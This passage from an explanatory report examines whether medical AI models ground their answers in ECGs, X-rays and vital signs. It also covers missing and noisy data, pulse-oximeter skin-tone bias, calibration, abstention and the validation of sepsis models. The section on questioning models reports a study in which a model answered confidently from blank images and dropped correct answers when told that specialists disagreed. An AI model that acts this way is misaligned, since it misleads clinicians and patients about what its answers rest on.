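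Replacing an X-ray with one that has the opposite label is a stronger test than removing it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), the models that did use the image answered "no" to every question about whether a finding was present when given noise or an ordinary photograph instead. "No" is correct for a healthy patient, so accuracy can look respectable even without the X-ray. The study's main test is therefore this replacement, which changes the correct answer.

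### A step-by-step examination on ECGs

*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can show where on an ECG their diagnosis comes from. It has more than 6,400 cases covering 17 diagnoses, split between PTB-XL and a Boston hospital's ECGs. In about half the cases, the patient has the diagnosis in question.

Each case opens with a direct question, for example whether the ECG suggests complete left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's wiring that delays the contraction of its left side. Whatever the answer, the model then goes through four steps:

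1. **Choose the criterion.** The model selects what to check for this diagnosis, here a prolonged QRS complex.
2. **Find it.** The model answers whether the QRS is prolonged on this ECG.
3. **Locate and measure it.** The model selects the stretch of the recording that shows the finding and the range its duration falls in, such as 130 to 140 milliseconds. For some findings it also selects the leads.
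4. **Decide.** The model answers that the diagnosis is present, that it is absent, or that further findings are required.

A long QRS alone does not establish this diagnosis, so the correct decision is that more findings are needed, and the steps repeat with the next finding. A patient with the condition may need four rounds. The average case has 11 questions.

A program produced the answer key. It marked the waves on each ECG, measured them and used fixed thresholds to convert the measurements into findings. For example, it labeled a PR interval "prolonged" if it was above 200 milliseconds in most beats. It then combined the findings using diagrams that three specialists had approved. Oh and colleagues kept only ECGs for which the program's result matched the original diagnosis. The specialists checked 147 cases, and the researchers reviewed the others under the specialists' supervision.

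The program's near-perfect score for marking waves is weak evidence that its measurements are right. A boundary counted as correct if it fell within 150 milliseconds of an expert's mark, which is longer than a normal QRS, while the measurement questions use ranges 10 milliseconds wide. Better evidence comes from two physicians who worked from the ECG pictures without seeing the answer key. Their answers matched it on 93% to 100% of the measurement questions.

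These are the results on PTB-XL. The physicians answered a subset of 73 cases.

| | First diagnosis correct | Whole chain correct | Steps passed per finding, of 4 | Decision correct when given the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.67% | 6.26% | 1.99 | 85.73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.72% | 6.84% | 2.08 | 91.96% |
| GEM, ECG-specific | 84.40% | 4.35% | 1.34 | 67.28% |
| ECG-R1, ECG-specific | 85.86% | 6.42% | 1.79 | 22.60% |
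| Random answers | 49.65% | 0.24% | 0.32 | 33.70% |
| General practitioner | 86.30% | 56.16% | 3.47 | 72.60% |
| Internal medicine specialist | 86.30% | 71.23% | 3.73 | 89.04% |

ECG-R1, which Jin and colleagues trained on a reading protocol, made the first diagnosis about as accurately as the physicians. Its training included other material from both ECG collections, which may have given it an advantage. ECG-R1 completed the whole chain in only one case in 16, about as often as GPT-5.2, which was much worse at the first diagnosis. Results on the Boston ECGs were similar.

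### What the models do when given the right findings

For the last column, the researchers supplied the correct answers to all the earlier steps and asked only for the final decision. A high score means that a model can reason from findings to a diagnosis. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did this well, so their failures come mainly from misreading the trace. A hospital could therefore use a measurement program to extract the findings and the language model to interpret them, as in the tool-based systems described earlier, if the program measures correctly.

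ECG-R1's score of 22.60% is misleading. The model often answered that further findings were required when it already had them all. In a separate test that allowed only yes or no, it was about 90% accurate when given all the findings. The low score mostly reflects the unfamiliar third option, because ECG-R1 had learned to answer in a narrow format.

### Is a complete chain too much to ask?

Oh and colleagues concede that requiring a complete chain may be too strict, and note that experienced doctors often confirm a diagnosis from one decisive finding without checking the rest. The requirement also compounds small error rates. If a model had a 78% chance of answering each of 11 questions correctly, and its errors were independent, it would complete 0.78¹¹ ≈ 6.5% of chains. At 95% per question, it would complete 57%, about the same as the general practitioner. A completion rate of 6% can therefore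 accompany much higher accuracy on individual questions, and is better compared with the physicians' 56% to 71% than with 100%.

The more lenient measures do not change the conclusion much. When the researchers forgave wrong decisions made before the last finding, GPT-5.2's completion rate rose to 8.33% and Gemini 3 Flash's to 11.28%. When they removed the answer options for locating and measuring, so that models had to write down a time and a value, the scores fell slightly. Accuracy on each type of question shows where the difficulty lies. These figures are for the same 73 cases:

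| Question | GEM | ECG-R1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which criterion? | 60.4% | 85.2% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Is the finding present? | 63.7% | 73.1% | 61.0% | 93.4% |
| In which leads? | 48.8% | 53.7% | 68.3% | 100% |
| Where in the recording? | 27.5% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
| In which range is the measurement? | 26.2% | 29.9% | 36.4% | 100% |

Guessing would score about 25% for the position in the recording and 20% for the measurement, so both ECG-specific models were close to guessing. The benchmark also leaves out noisy recordings and borderline values, which makes it easier than routine practice. The newest general model in the table dates from December 2025, and later models may do better. ECG interpretation was still the weakest task in *CardioBench* (2026), a test of general models on heart care. The average ECG score was 17.25, while scores for other heart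 images ranged from 35 to 52.

The study also repeated the examination without the ECG and with an unrelated ECG from a case with a different diagnosis:

| PTB-XL | Correct ECG | No ECG | Another ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-R1, first diagnosis | 85.9% | 50.1% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, first diagnosis | 63.7% | 55.1% | 55.5% |
| ECG-R1, steps passed | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, steps passed | 2.08 | 1.88 | 1.85 |

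ECG-R1's first diagnosis clearly depends on the trace, since its accuracy falls almost to chance without the right one. The supporting details hardly depend on it. Oh and colleagues report that models kept 72% to 91% of their steps without the right ECG. This range overstates the problem somewhat, because choosing a criterion requires only medical knowledge, but the correct ECG still added less than 0.4 of a step.

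A model can reach a diagnosis from the overall pattern of a trace without locating any particular finding, as many ECG classifiers do. A language model also writes an explanation that cites leads and measurements. This is risky because a doctor would use the explanation to check the diagnosis, but it is the part of the output least connected to the signal.

### Why training and grading hide the problem

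Developers often train models on explanations that another language model wrote. For *ECG-LLM*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B wrote questions and answers from each patient's measurements and diagnoses, without access to the waveform. Other teams supply the diagnosis and have the language model explain it.

Suppose the diagnosis is left bundle branch block. The language model writes an explanation using the features textbooks list, including a notched R wave in the leads that face the heart's left side. If this patient's trace has no notch, the explanation is wrong, but nothing in the process detects the error. A model trained on thousands of such examples learns to mention the notch whenever the overall pattern suggests the block.

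Grading often has the same problem. A second language model, which never receives the trace, compares the answer with a reference explanation written in the same way, so an answer that mentions the notch scores well. The score measures whether the answer is plausible and resembles the reference, so a hallucination that also appears in the reference raises the score.

*ECG-LLM* partly avoids this because it compares generated reports with diagnoses from ECG machines or the original reports. However, GPT-OSS-20B both wrote much of the training material and graded the results. The researchers describe this grading as a way to compare models on a large scale, not a substitute for review by cardiologists.

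Automatic graders make ordinary mistakes too. A separate 2025 project, also named *ECG-LLM*, trained text-only models to answer questions about electrocardiography. A human expert checked 20 of the automatic grades and agreed with 16. In the other four, the grader had marked the answer wrong, but the expert considered it correct or partly correct.

A program that compares statements with measurements does not have these weaknesses. *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* (2026) describes an evaluation that checks written reports against the heart rate, PR interval and QRS duration measured on the ECG. Oh and colleagues use a language model only to match each answer to one of the fixed options, which is much easier than judging an explanation.

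### Did protocol-based training improve grounding?

Besides building a textbook protocol into the training examples, Jin and colleagues rewarded their model for including key phrases from a reference interpretation. DeepSeek extracted up to three phrases for each of the six steps in that reference, and the reward for a step was

r = (phrases that appear in the model's answer) / (all phrases for that step)

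If the reference for a step has "prolonged QRS", "notched R wave" and "no ST elevation", and the answer contains two of these, the score r is 2/3. Training averaged this score over the six steps and added it to a reward for the correct diagnosis. The reference came from real measurements, so the phrases should usually be true. But a model that has recognised the block can predict most of them from the diagnosis, without locating the features in the signal.

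The table compares GEM with ECG-R1 before and after the reward stage. DeepSeek graded the first row, and the other rows come from the ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark on PTB-XL.

| Measure | GEM | ECG-R1 before rewards | ECG-R1 after rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of ECG features, out of 100 | 65.34 | 79.92 | 80.57 |
| First diagnosis correct | 84.40% | 85.38% | 85.86% |
| Whole chain correct | 4.35% | 5.90% | 6.42% |
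| Steps passed, of 4 | 1.34 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

ECG-R1 used ECG features far better than GEM did, according to DeepSeek's grading. On the benchmark, the improvement was smaller and was mostly in knowing what to check. ECG-R1 chose the right criterion in 85% of questions, compared with GEM's 60%, and was better at judging whether a finding was present. It was no better at locating findings on PTB-XL, but it scored 38% to GEM's 27% on the Boston ECGs. It gained only two to four points in measuring findings on either set. The evidence rewards raised the rate of complete chains by half a point and did not increase the number of steps passed. Overall, protocol-based training improved diagnosis a little and reasoning somewhat more, but measurement remained almost as poor as before.

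### Did guide-based prompting?

*Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs* (Vuong, Bui and colleagues, 2026) puts the medical knowledge in the prompt instead. A classifier estimates the probability of each of five broad diagnoses from a picture of the ECG. A second picture highlights the regions that most influenced the classifier. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then writes a report from both pictures, the probabilities and a guide to ECG interpretation that GPT-4o mini condensed from textbooks.

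With the guide, the reports' average BERTScore rose from 0.818 to 0.953. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning by comparing vectors for their words. Given reports written with and without the guide, Gemini chose the guided ones in 62% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 76%. GPT-4o mini had also written the guide, so its choices may have been biased towards its own phrasing.

Neither measure tests whether the reports are grounded in the ECG. The guide is the same for every patient, so it contains no information about a particular trace and can mainly bring the wording closer to textbooks and reference reports. Vuong and colleagues did not swap or remove the ECG to see whether the reports changed. The reports also repeat the classifier's errors. The classifier detected only 44% of heart attacks, so a well-written report that follows it would miss many of the others.

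### Does it help to question the model?

A clinician who doubts an answer might ask the model whether it is sure. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, tested whether the model's reply reveals that it guessed. They used 60 questions from the Italian state examination for doctors, each with an image, such as an ECG or X-ray, that candidates were supposed to interpret. In earlier runs, a leading commercial model had answered 38 correctly every time, with or without the image. It had answered only four correctly with the image but not without it.

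With a blank image, the model pointed out the problem in 35 of the 60 questions but still gave a confident answer in 29 of those. When the researchers challenged its answers, those given with the real image were not consistently more stable than those given with a blank one. A simple request to reconsider changed 62.5% of the answers given with the real image and 51.8% of those given with a blank one. When the researchers claimed that three specialists disagreed, the figures were 94.4% and 98.1%.

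Felizzi and colleagues also warn that 99 of 100 changed answers went from right to wrong. That count covers only questions the model had been answering correctly, so almost any change had to be for the worse. The test shows that how firmly a model keeps its answer when challenged doesn't indicate whether it used the image, but it cannot show how often a challenge would correct a wrong answer.

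## What happens when signals are missing, noisy or unfamiliar?

Researchers test grounding by removing or swapping signals on purpose. On a ward, the same thing happens by accident when a finger clip falls off or someone files an ECG under the wrong patient. Losing a signal may lower the score of a model that uses it well more than that of a model that barely uses it, so a stable score can mean that the model was making little use of the signal.

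### Missing inputs

When a sensor falls off, the software has to fill the gap with a value such as zero, the last reading or an average, and the model may treat it as a real measurement. In the surgical part of Actionwave, Peng and colleagues switched off half the sensors during testing, and the AUROC fell from 0.619 to 0.583. Since guessing scores 0.5, the model lost about 30% of its advantage over chance. It had already learned to handle the ordinary gaps in surgical records, but its performance still fell when sensors were suddenly lost.

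AUROC can understate how much missing data harms a model's performance. *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction* (2026) tested several methods as the share of missing modalities rose from 56% to 90%. For one of them, RedCore, AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.910, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which depends more on whether alerts are correct, fell from 0.672 to 0.624.

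A simple remedy is to keep a separate model for each input and fall back on whichever is available. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, did this for vital signs and notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care:

| Inputs available | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and notes | 0.891 | 0.565 |
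| Notes only | 0.873 | 0.473 |
| Vital signs only | 0.854 | 0.456 |

Some of this loss comes from recalibration rather than the missing input. The notes model scored an AUPRC of 0.526 before the team recalibrated it for use as a fallback. Their method, isotonic regression, assigns one observed frequency to each range of raw scores, so patients in the same range tie even if their raw scores differed. A hospital could keep the raw score for ranking patients and show the recalibrated one to staff.

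A model can also seem robust because it hardly uses the missing input. *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment* (2026) removed 30% of the monitoring channels from a model that also used notes, diagnosis codes and operational data. The AUROC for predicting readmission fell from 0.8258 to 0.8254. The paper attributes this to the other inputs compensating for the loss, but the AUROC would also barely change if the model had hardly used the monitoring data. Retraining the model without any monitoring data would help separate these explanations.

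Developers can also train a model for gaps by removing inputs at random, which is called modality dropout. For each training example, the software draws a mask *m*, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per input, and adjusts the model to reduce the average of

L(f(m · x), y)

where *x* is the inputs, *y* the true outcome, *f* the model and *L* the penalty for a wrong prediction. If the software removes vital signs and notes independently, each 20% of the time, the model trains on both in 64% of examples, on one alone in 32% and on neither in 4%. It therefore learns to make predictions from either input alone. The mask usually goes into the model as well, to distinguish a missing reading from a reading of zero.

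Real gaps are not random. A sensor clip is more likely to fall off a restless patient, and a note is more likely to be late when the doctor is busy with an emergency. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026), every test sample lacked at least 55% of its possible values, and the pattern of gaps seemed related to how ill patients were. Training a model with randomly removed signals does not teach it such patterns. Peng and colleagues tested a pretraining method that hides channels at random. It was among the best methods on average in intensive care but made predictions of kidney injury worse.

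*OC-Distill* (2026) deals with late notes by using them only during training, so the model needs only live vital signs at the bedside. *Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring* (2026) reconstructs the missing input from the available one, and found that rebuilding measurements from notes was generally more reliable than the reverse. Reconstruction is risky for an alarm because the estimate will tend towards what is typical for similar patients, and the alarm has to detect what is unusual.

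### Noise and artefact

A noisy signal can be worse than a missing one because it may look like a real finding. A hand that trembles five times a second adds 300 waves a minute to an ECG, which is a typical rate for atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder. Movement and poor circulation distort the PPG. A microphone in a shared room may record a visitor's cough, and a speech recogniser may add words from the television to the patient's transcript.

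Errors in vital signs reach hospital databases. The intensive care records in *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) include a breathing rate of 197 a minute and an oxygen saturation of 0%, although all the patients survived the first 24 hours. The harm depends on how a model summarises the readings. If five breathing rates are 19, 20, 197, 21 and 20, the median is 20, but the mean is 55 and the maximum is 197. If a classifier uses the maximum of the past 12 hours, as the Wigan model does for some signs, one false reading could make it wrong for all of that time.

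A fixed program can delete impossible values, but it would keep a false pulse reading of 140, which is possible. Comparing sensors catches more errors. If the ECG gives a pulse of 150 and the PPG gives 75, the ECG software has probably counted two waves per beat. When a reading does not fit the patient, the review *Pulse Oximetry* recommends checking the probe's contact and position, then the circulation and waveform, and confirming with a blood sample if doubt remains. For sound, software can label speakers and leave out speech that it cannot attribute to the patient.

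Noise also changes how a multimodal model combines its inputs. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) gradually blurred images shown to a model. Accuracy fell gradually when the model was given only the image, but when the prompt also contained text that contradicted the image, the model's answers shifted abruptly from matching the image to matching the text. A small loss of quality in a vital-sign trace could therefore have a large effect on the answer if the notes contradict the trace.

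### When the note and the trace disagree

A morning note may describe a patient as stable when the afternoon's ECG shows otherwise. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, created such conflicts with chest X-rays. Models had to classify each of 1,000 cases as normal or abnormal from an X-ray and its text. The team then swapped in either the text or the X-ray of a patient with the opposite diagnosis and scored the answers against the original patient's diagnosis.

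| Accuracy | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen-2 VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original X-ray and text | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Text swapped | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| X-ray swapped | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Text only | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| X-ray only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The answers followed the text almost every time. A model scores well in the third row only if the new X-ray has no effect on its answer, so a high score there is not a success.

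If a model has to choose between conflicting sources, following the text is defensible. Suppose the text alone leads GPT-5 to the right answer 83% of the time and the X-ray alone 67% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the text is right in 0.83 × 0.33 / (0.83 × 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67) ≈ 71% of cases. However, the text is not always the better source, since a note can be hours older than the trace. The larger problem is that a yes-or-no answer hides the conflict from the doctor.

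Models do not always favor text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested 13 multimodal models and found that which input had more influence depended on the order of the inputs, the dataset and the model family. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a result from one model applies to another.

Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *ECG Mirage*, tested what happens when an emergency patient's record comes with another patient's ECG. They used two methods to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to predict admission to intensive care. LoRA adds small trainable layers throughout the model. Visual prompt tuning trains only four extra vectors, which can affect the answer only through the image. This method then rewards the model for making the correct answer more likely with the right ECG than with the wrong one. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing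 gives 50%.

| Training | Patient's own ECG | Another patient's ECG | No ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 52.5% | 53.4% |
| LoRA | 74.7% | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| Visual prompt tuning | 70.6% | 54.1% | 55.5% |

The untrained model barely beat guessing, so its results show little about how it used the ECG. LoRA produced the most accurate model, but the ECG did not improve its accuracy. Visual prompt tuning made the model depend on the ECG, but its accuracy was lower with the right ECG and collapsed without it. Neither method produced the ideal model, which would match LoRA's accuracy without an ECG and exceed it with one.

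Software can check for mismatched inputs before a model combines them. *SHIFT-M3* (Khan and Siddique, 2026) compares a language model's interpretation of each ECG with a summary of the clinical report. The program caught 97.6% of complete swaps and wrongly flagged 5% of matching records. If one record in 1,000 were mismatched, checking 100,000 records would produce about 98 correct flags and 5,000 false ones, so routine use would need a stricter threshold.

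Another option is to have the model report the conflict. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) includes a prompt that asks the model to list the image evidence and the text's claims separately and state whether they conflict. The prompt also gives priority to the image, which would be the wrong rule for a noisy trace. *Tri-PvP* (2026) tests models with conflicting images, sounds and texts, and records whether a response acknowledges the disagreement. This suits a ward better than scoring only the final answer.

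Late fusion handles conflict more predictably. Bakumenko and colleagues add the two models' log-odds with fixed weights. In the 16.1% of stays where the models disagreed, the average combined risk was 31.1%, close to the actual death rate of 27.9%. The notes model gave the higher risk in 360 of these 394 stays, but many of these were probably not real conflicts, because that model greatly overestimated risk before recalibration.

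### Unfamiliar patients and devices

A model may also receive complete, clean data that differ from its training data. The appendicitis classifier that Bateni and Abdolali trained in Regensburg lost much of its accuracy in Düsseldorf. One remedy is to retrain part of the model on data from local patients. When Peng and colleagues moved waveform models to a newer set of intensive care records, retraining only the final layer gave the largest average gain.

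Some differences come from the sensor. A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation from how much red and infrared light each pulse of blood absorbs. According to *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, which describes experiments on live pigs, skin pigment weakens the change in red-light absorption as oxygen falls, so the displayed saturation falls less than the true saturation.

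In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) compared five fingertip oximeters with arterial blood samples in 903 patients in English intensive care units. They measured skin tone with an optical instrument. Readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on darker skin and 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin, depending on the device. These were low-cost devices for home use, so the figures may not apply to hospital monitors.

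A small error in measured oxygen saturation can change a patient's NEWS2 score, which gives 2 points for 93% but only 1 for 94%. Bias in pulse oximetry also affects other measures of severity. In a study at Mass General Brigham, oxygen-based scoring of sleep apnoea identified roughly 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white participants, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026).

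Fusion can make this bias worse, because one false reading may enter a model several times. The Wigan classifier uses the oxygen reading directly and again through the NEWS2 score. A doctor may also write "saturation normal" in the notes, which a language model then treats as a separate finding. In an invented example, a patient has a 10% risk of deterioration and a normal saturation multiplies the odds by 0.3. Counting the reading once lowers the risk to about 3%, but counting it three times, as if the findings were independent, lowers it to 0.3%. A well-trained model would learn that the inputs overlap, but it would learn the overlap for the average patient, and the error is larger for patients with darker skin.

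Velichkovska and colleagues showed that the bias is detectable in the data. They trained classifiers to tell Black patients from white patients of similar age, diagnosis and severity. The AUROC was 0.72 with heart rate, breathing rate and pulse oximeter readings, and 0.60 when saturation from arterial blood replaced the pulse oximeter readings. Leaving race out of the inputs therefore does not remove information about it, although this does not prove that a deterioration model would treat the groups differently.

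Changing the fusion method can only partly help. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (Hooman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) weights each modality by how much it contributes to fairness between groups, but a lower weight on the vital signs would not correct a false reading that a doctor had copied into the notes. Better sensors would remove the error at its source. In the pilot study *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a prototype showed almost no difference by skin tone, but it is not yet approved for clinical use. The US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on testing oximeters in January 2025, and its *Pulse Oximeters* page still lists the guidance as a draft.

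### Can staff rely on the stated risk?

A model can rank patients correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. A common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted and observed risk:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |predicted risk in bin b − observed risk in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Peng and colleagues reduced the intensive care inputs from 62 channels to the ten with the highest clinical priority. The average AUROC stayed about the same, the AUPRC hardly changed (0.098 to 0.096) and training used about 30% less memory. But the ECE rose from 0.178 to 0.228, so the average gap between predicted and observed risk was almost 23 percentage points. Most of these errors were probably overestimates, because a model cannot underestimate a 5% risk by more than 5 points. A hospital that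 chose the smaller sensor set based on AUROC would not notice the poor calibration until staff relied on the predicted percentages.

Developers can take a language model's probability that the next token is "yes", or the model can write a figure such as "90%" in its answer. Training fits a classifier's output to past outcomes, but a prompted language model's probabilities have no such link to a hospital's patients. MedJev's token probabilities and the written probabilities that Turtel and colleagues collected were both poor until the researchers fitted them to real outcomes. The Actionwave figures show that a classifier's probabilities also need checking, so the advantage of classifiers is smaller than it seems.

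### Declining to predict

A system can also give no prediction for a patient who is too unfamiliar, which is called abstention. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, built this into the original COMPOSER, the sepsis classifier that a later team combined with a language model. It works in three stages:

1. An encoder turns the patient's measurements and their timing into a short vector, in a way that reduces the effect of missing data and local testing habits.
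2. A method called conformal prediction compares the vector with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the patient does not fit the examples well enough, the output is "indeterminate".
3. Otherwise, a classifier calculates the risk of sepsis.

To illustrate the second stage, suppose the system stores 1,000 examples and only ten are as unusual as the new patient. The patient's conformity is then 10 / 1,000 = 1%, so a system with a 5% limit would not give a score.

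The team trained COMPOSER at one hospital and tested it at a second, comparing it with a plain neural network that had the same inputs. The table shows what both models' false-alarm rates would mean for a unit with 20 patients.

| Second hospital | Plain network | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: false alarms a day | 142 | 21 |
| Intensive care: PPV | 23.0% | 24.3% |
| Emergency department: false alarms a day | 83 | 18 |
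| Emergency department: PPV | 13.0% | 13.4% |

False alarms fell by 78% to 85%, but PPV barely changed, so staff would have had far fewer alarms to answer, but each was hardly more likely to be right. If both measures count the same alarms, correct alarms must have fallen by almost as much as false ones. Many of the lost correct alarms may have been repeats for the same patient, since COMPOSER raised at least one correct alarm for more than 90% of septic patients. The plain network also lacked COMPOSER's first stage, so abstention may not explain the whole reduction.

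Across the test groups, COMPOSER gave no score for roughly 20% of the prediction windows without sepsis and 8% of those with it. In the median group, 1.1% of septic patients received no score in the period before sepsis. Shashikumar and colleagues concede it is not obvious what staff should do with an indeterminate result. They suggest separating cases by how much data is missing, so that the system could, for example, recommend a blood test. They also suggest treating a rising share of indeterminate results as a sign that the model needs retraining.

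COMPOSER-LLM, the later version with a language model, keeps the abstention step and applies it before the language model processes any notes. The check covers only the structured data, so a patient with ordinary measurements could still pass it with notes unlike anything in the language model's training.

### Repeated runs and delay

Unlike a classifier, a language model may give different outputs for the same input, because it usually picks each token at random from the likely ones. In the thermal-camera study, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave different answers to identical requests for 4% of clips. If each hourly check had a 4% chance of giving a stray answer, 62% of 24-hour periods would contain at least one (1 − 0.96²⁴).

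Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change a model's answer. Restrepo and colleagues switched off random token choice and gave each model four prompts with the same meaning. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the swapped-input tests, GPT-5 scored 0.753 and MedGemma 1.5, a medical model, scored 0.420. If "normal" and "abnormal" were equally common answers, two prompts would produce different answers in about 12% of cases for GPT-5 and 29% for MedGemma 1.5.

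Running the model three times and taking the majority answer, as COMPOSER-LLM does, reduces random variation. If each run were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 97% of the time. But if the model misreads the same blurred trace in every run, voting does not help.

Delay also matters when data stream continuously. A system that analyses signals in five-minute segments may start analysing a change up to five minutes after it occurs, and computation adds to the delay. If a language model takes 36 seconds per patient and processes 20 patients in turn, each round takes 12 minutes. If each patient's next segment arrives every five minutes, the queue keeps growing unless the system skips some segments.

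The acceptable delay depends on how early the warning comes. COMPOSER's emergency department alerts came a median of 2.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics, so a delay of a few minutes would matter little. With the same delay, an alert meant to come five minutes before a fall in blood pressure during surgery would arrive too late. Threshold alarms and fast classifiers should therefore run directly on the signal, and the language model can add its explanation later. Each explanation should show the time of the newest data it used, because the patient's condition may have changed since then.

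## How should such a system be tested?

A system that copes with missing sensors, noise and delay may still not help patients. Developers usually test in stages: on past records, on another hospital's records, silently on live patients, in live use with outcomes measured, in a randomised trial, and continuously after release. Many systems never get past the first stage. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a review of 29 studies, found that researchers had developed most models on past data and tested only a minority on live patients or in routine care.

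### Past records

A test on past records simulates a moment, T, at which the system would have had to make a prediction. In Actionwave, Peng and colleagues define each forecasting example by two windows of time:

inputs = [T − W, T)

outcome = [T + G, T + G + H)

W is how much past data the model receives, G is how much warning staff need, and H is how long after that the event can occur and still count. Suppose T is 14:00, W is five minutes, G is 15 minutes and H is one hour. The model receives data from 13:55 to 14:00, and the event counts if it happens between 14:15 and 15:15. Patients who already have the condition at 14:00 are not valid examples, because there is nothing left to predict.

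Leakage happens when a model receives information that nobody had at T, such as a blood result that the software files under the time the sample was taken instead of the time the result was reported. Length of stay, which the appendicitis classifier used, is a cruder example.

Information from test patients can also leak into a model's design. In *Predicting ICU Delirium with a Regularized Logistic Regression Model*, a small model scored an AUROC of 0.756 when the researchers chose its inputs using the whole dataset, but 0.700 when they used only the training patients in each round. Similarly, a developer who rewrites a prompt until the model gets the test cases right has in effect trained on them.

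The way test cases are selected can make the task easier than it is at the bedside. The Hypotension Prediction Index is a commercial score that uses the arterial pressure wave to warn of low blood pressure during surgery. Its developers took positive examples from the minutes before mean pressure fell below 65 mmHg, and negative examples from periods when it stayed above 75. In 2022 Enevoldsen and Vistisen argued that this selection inflated the index's accuracy. A reading of 70 mmHg could appear in the data only when pressure was about to fall below 65, so a model could learn that 70 predicts low blood pressure. During surgery, many patients stay near 70 without getting worse. A fair test includes these patients and compares the model with predictions based on current pressure alone.

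Language models may also have seen the test data during training. PTB-XL, the public ECG collection, is free to download with its diagnoses. The best-known intensive care records from Boston require registration, but papers and code that discuss them are public. MedJev's developers adapted it on notes from the hospital that also supplied its test patients, which makes this kind of exposure hard to rule out afterwards. The safest test set is a hospital's own unpublished records from after the model's training ended.

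### Another hospital: the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on their own patients. Its AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, it caught 33% of septic patients, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83 across external validations. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally did worse in outside tests than in the company's own.

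One likely cause was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so it could raise its score for sepsis that staff were already treating.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 live encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. They set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of septic patients.

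| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic encounters excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same encounters, the original's AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV 7% to 14%. Each hospital has to check the threshold for itself, because one that suits Emory would miss many more cases at Michigan, as the threshold row shows.

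The last row covers patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the score at that point, so the study left them out. If these patients are counted as missed cases, sensitivity at Michigan is 0.60 × 0.699, or about 42%.

The PPVs in the table also count an alert as correct if sepsis develops at any later point in the stay. In Oregon, a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 81 hours before sepsis, too early to guide treatment. When only alerts followed by sepsis within four hours counted as correct, PPV fell to 2–4%, and staff would have to assess 24 to 69 alerts for each correct one. These figures count every score above the threshold as an alert, and the model produces a score every 15 minutes. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the number of alerts substantially, but PPV stayed low.

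### When the label is a clinician's decision

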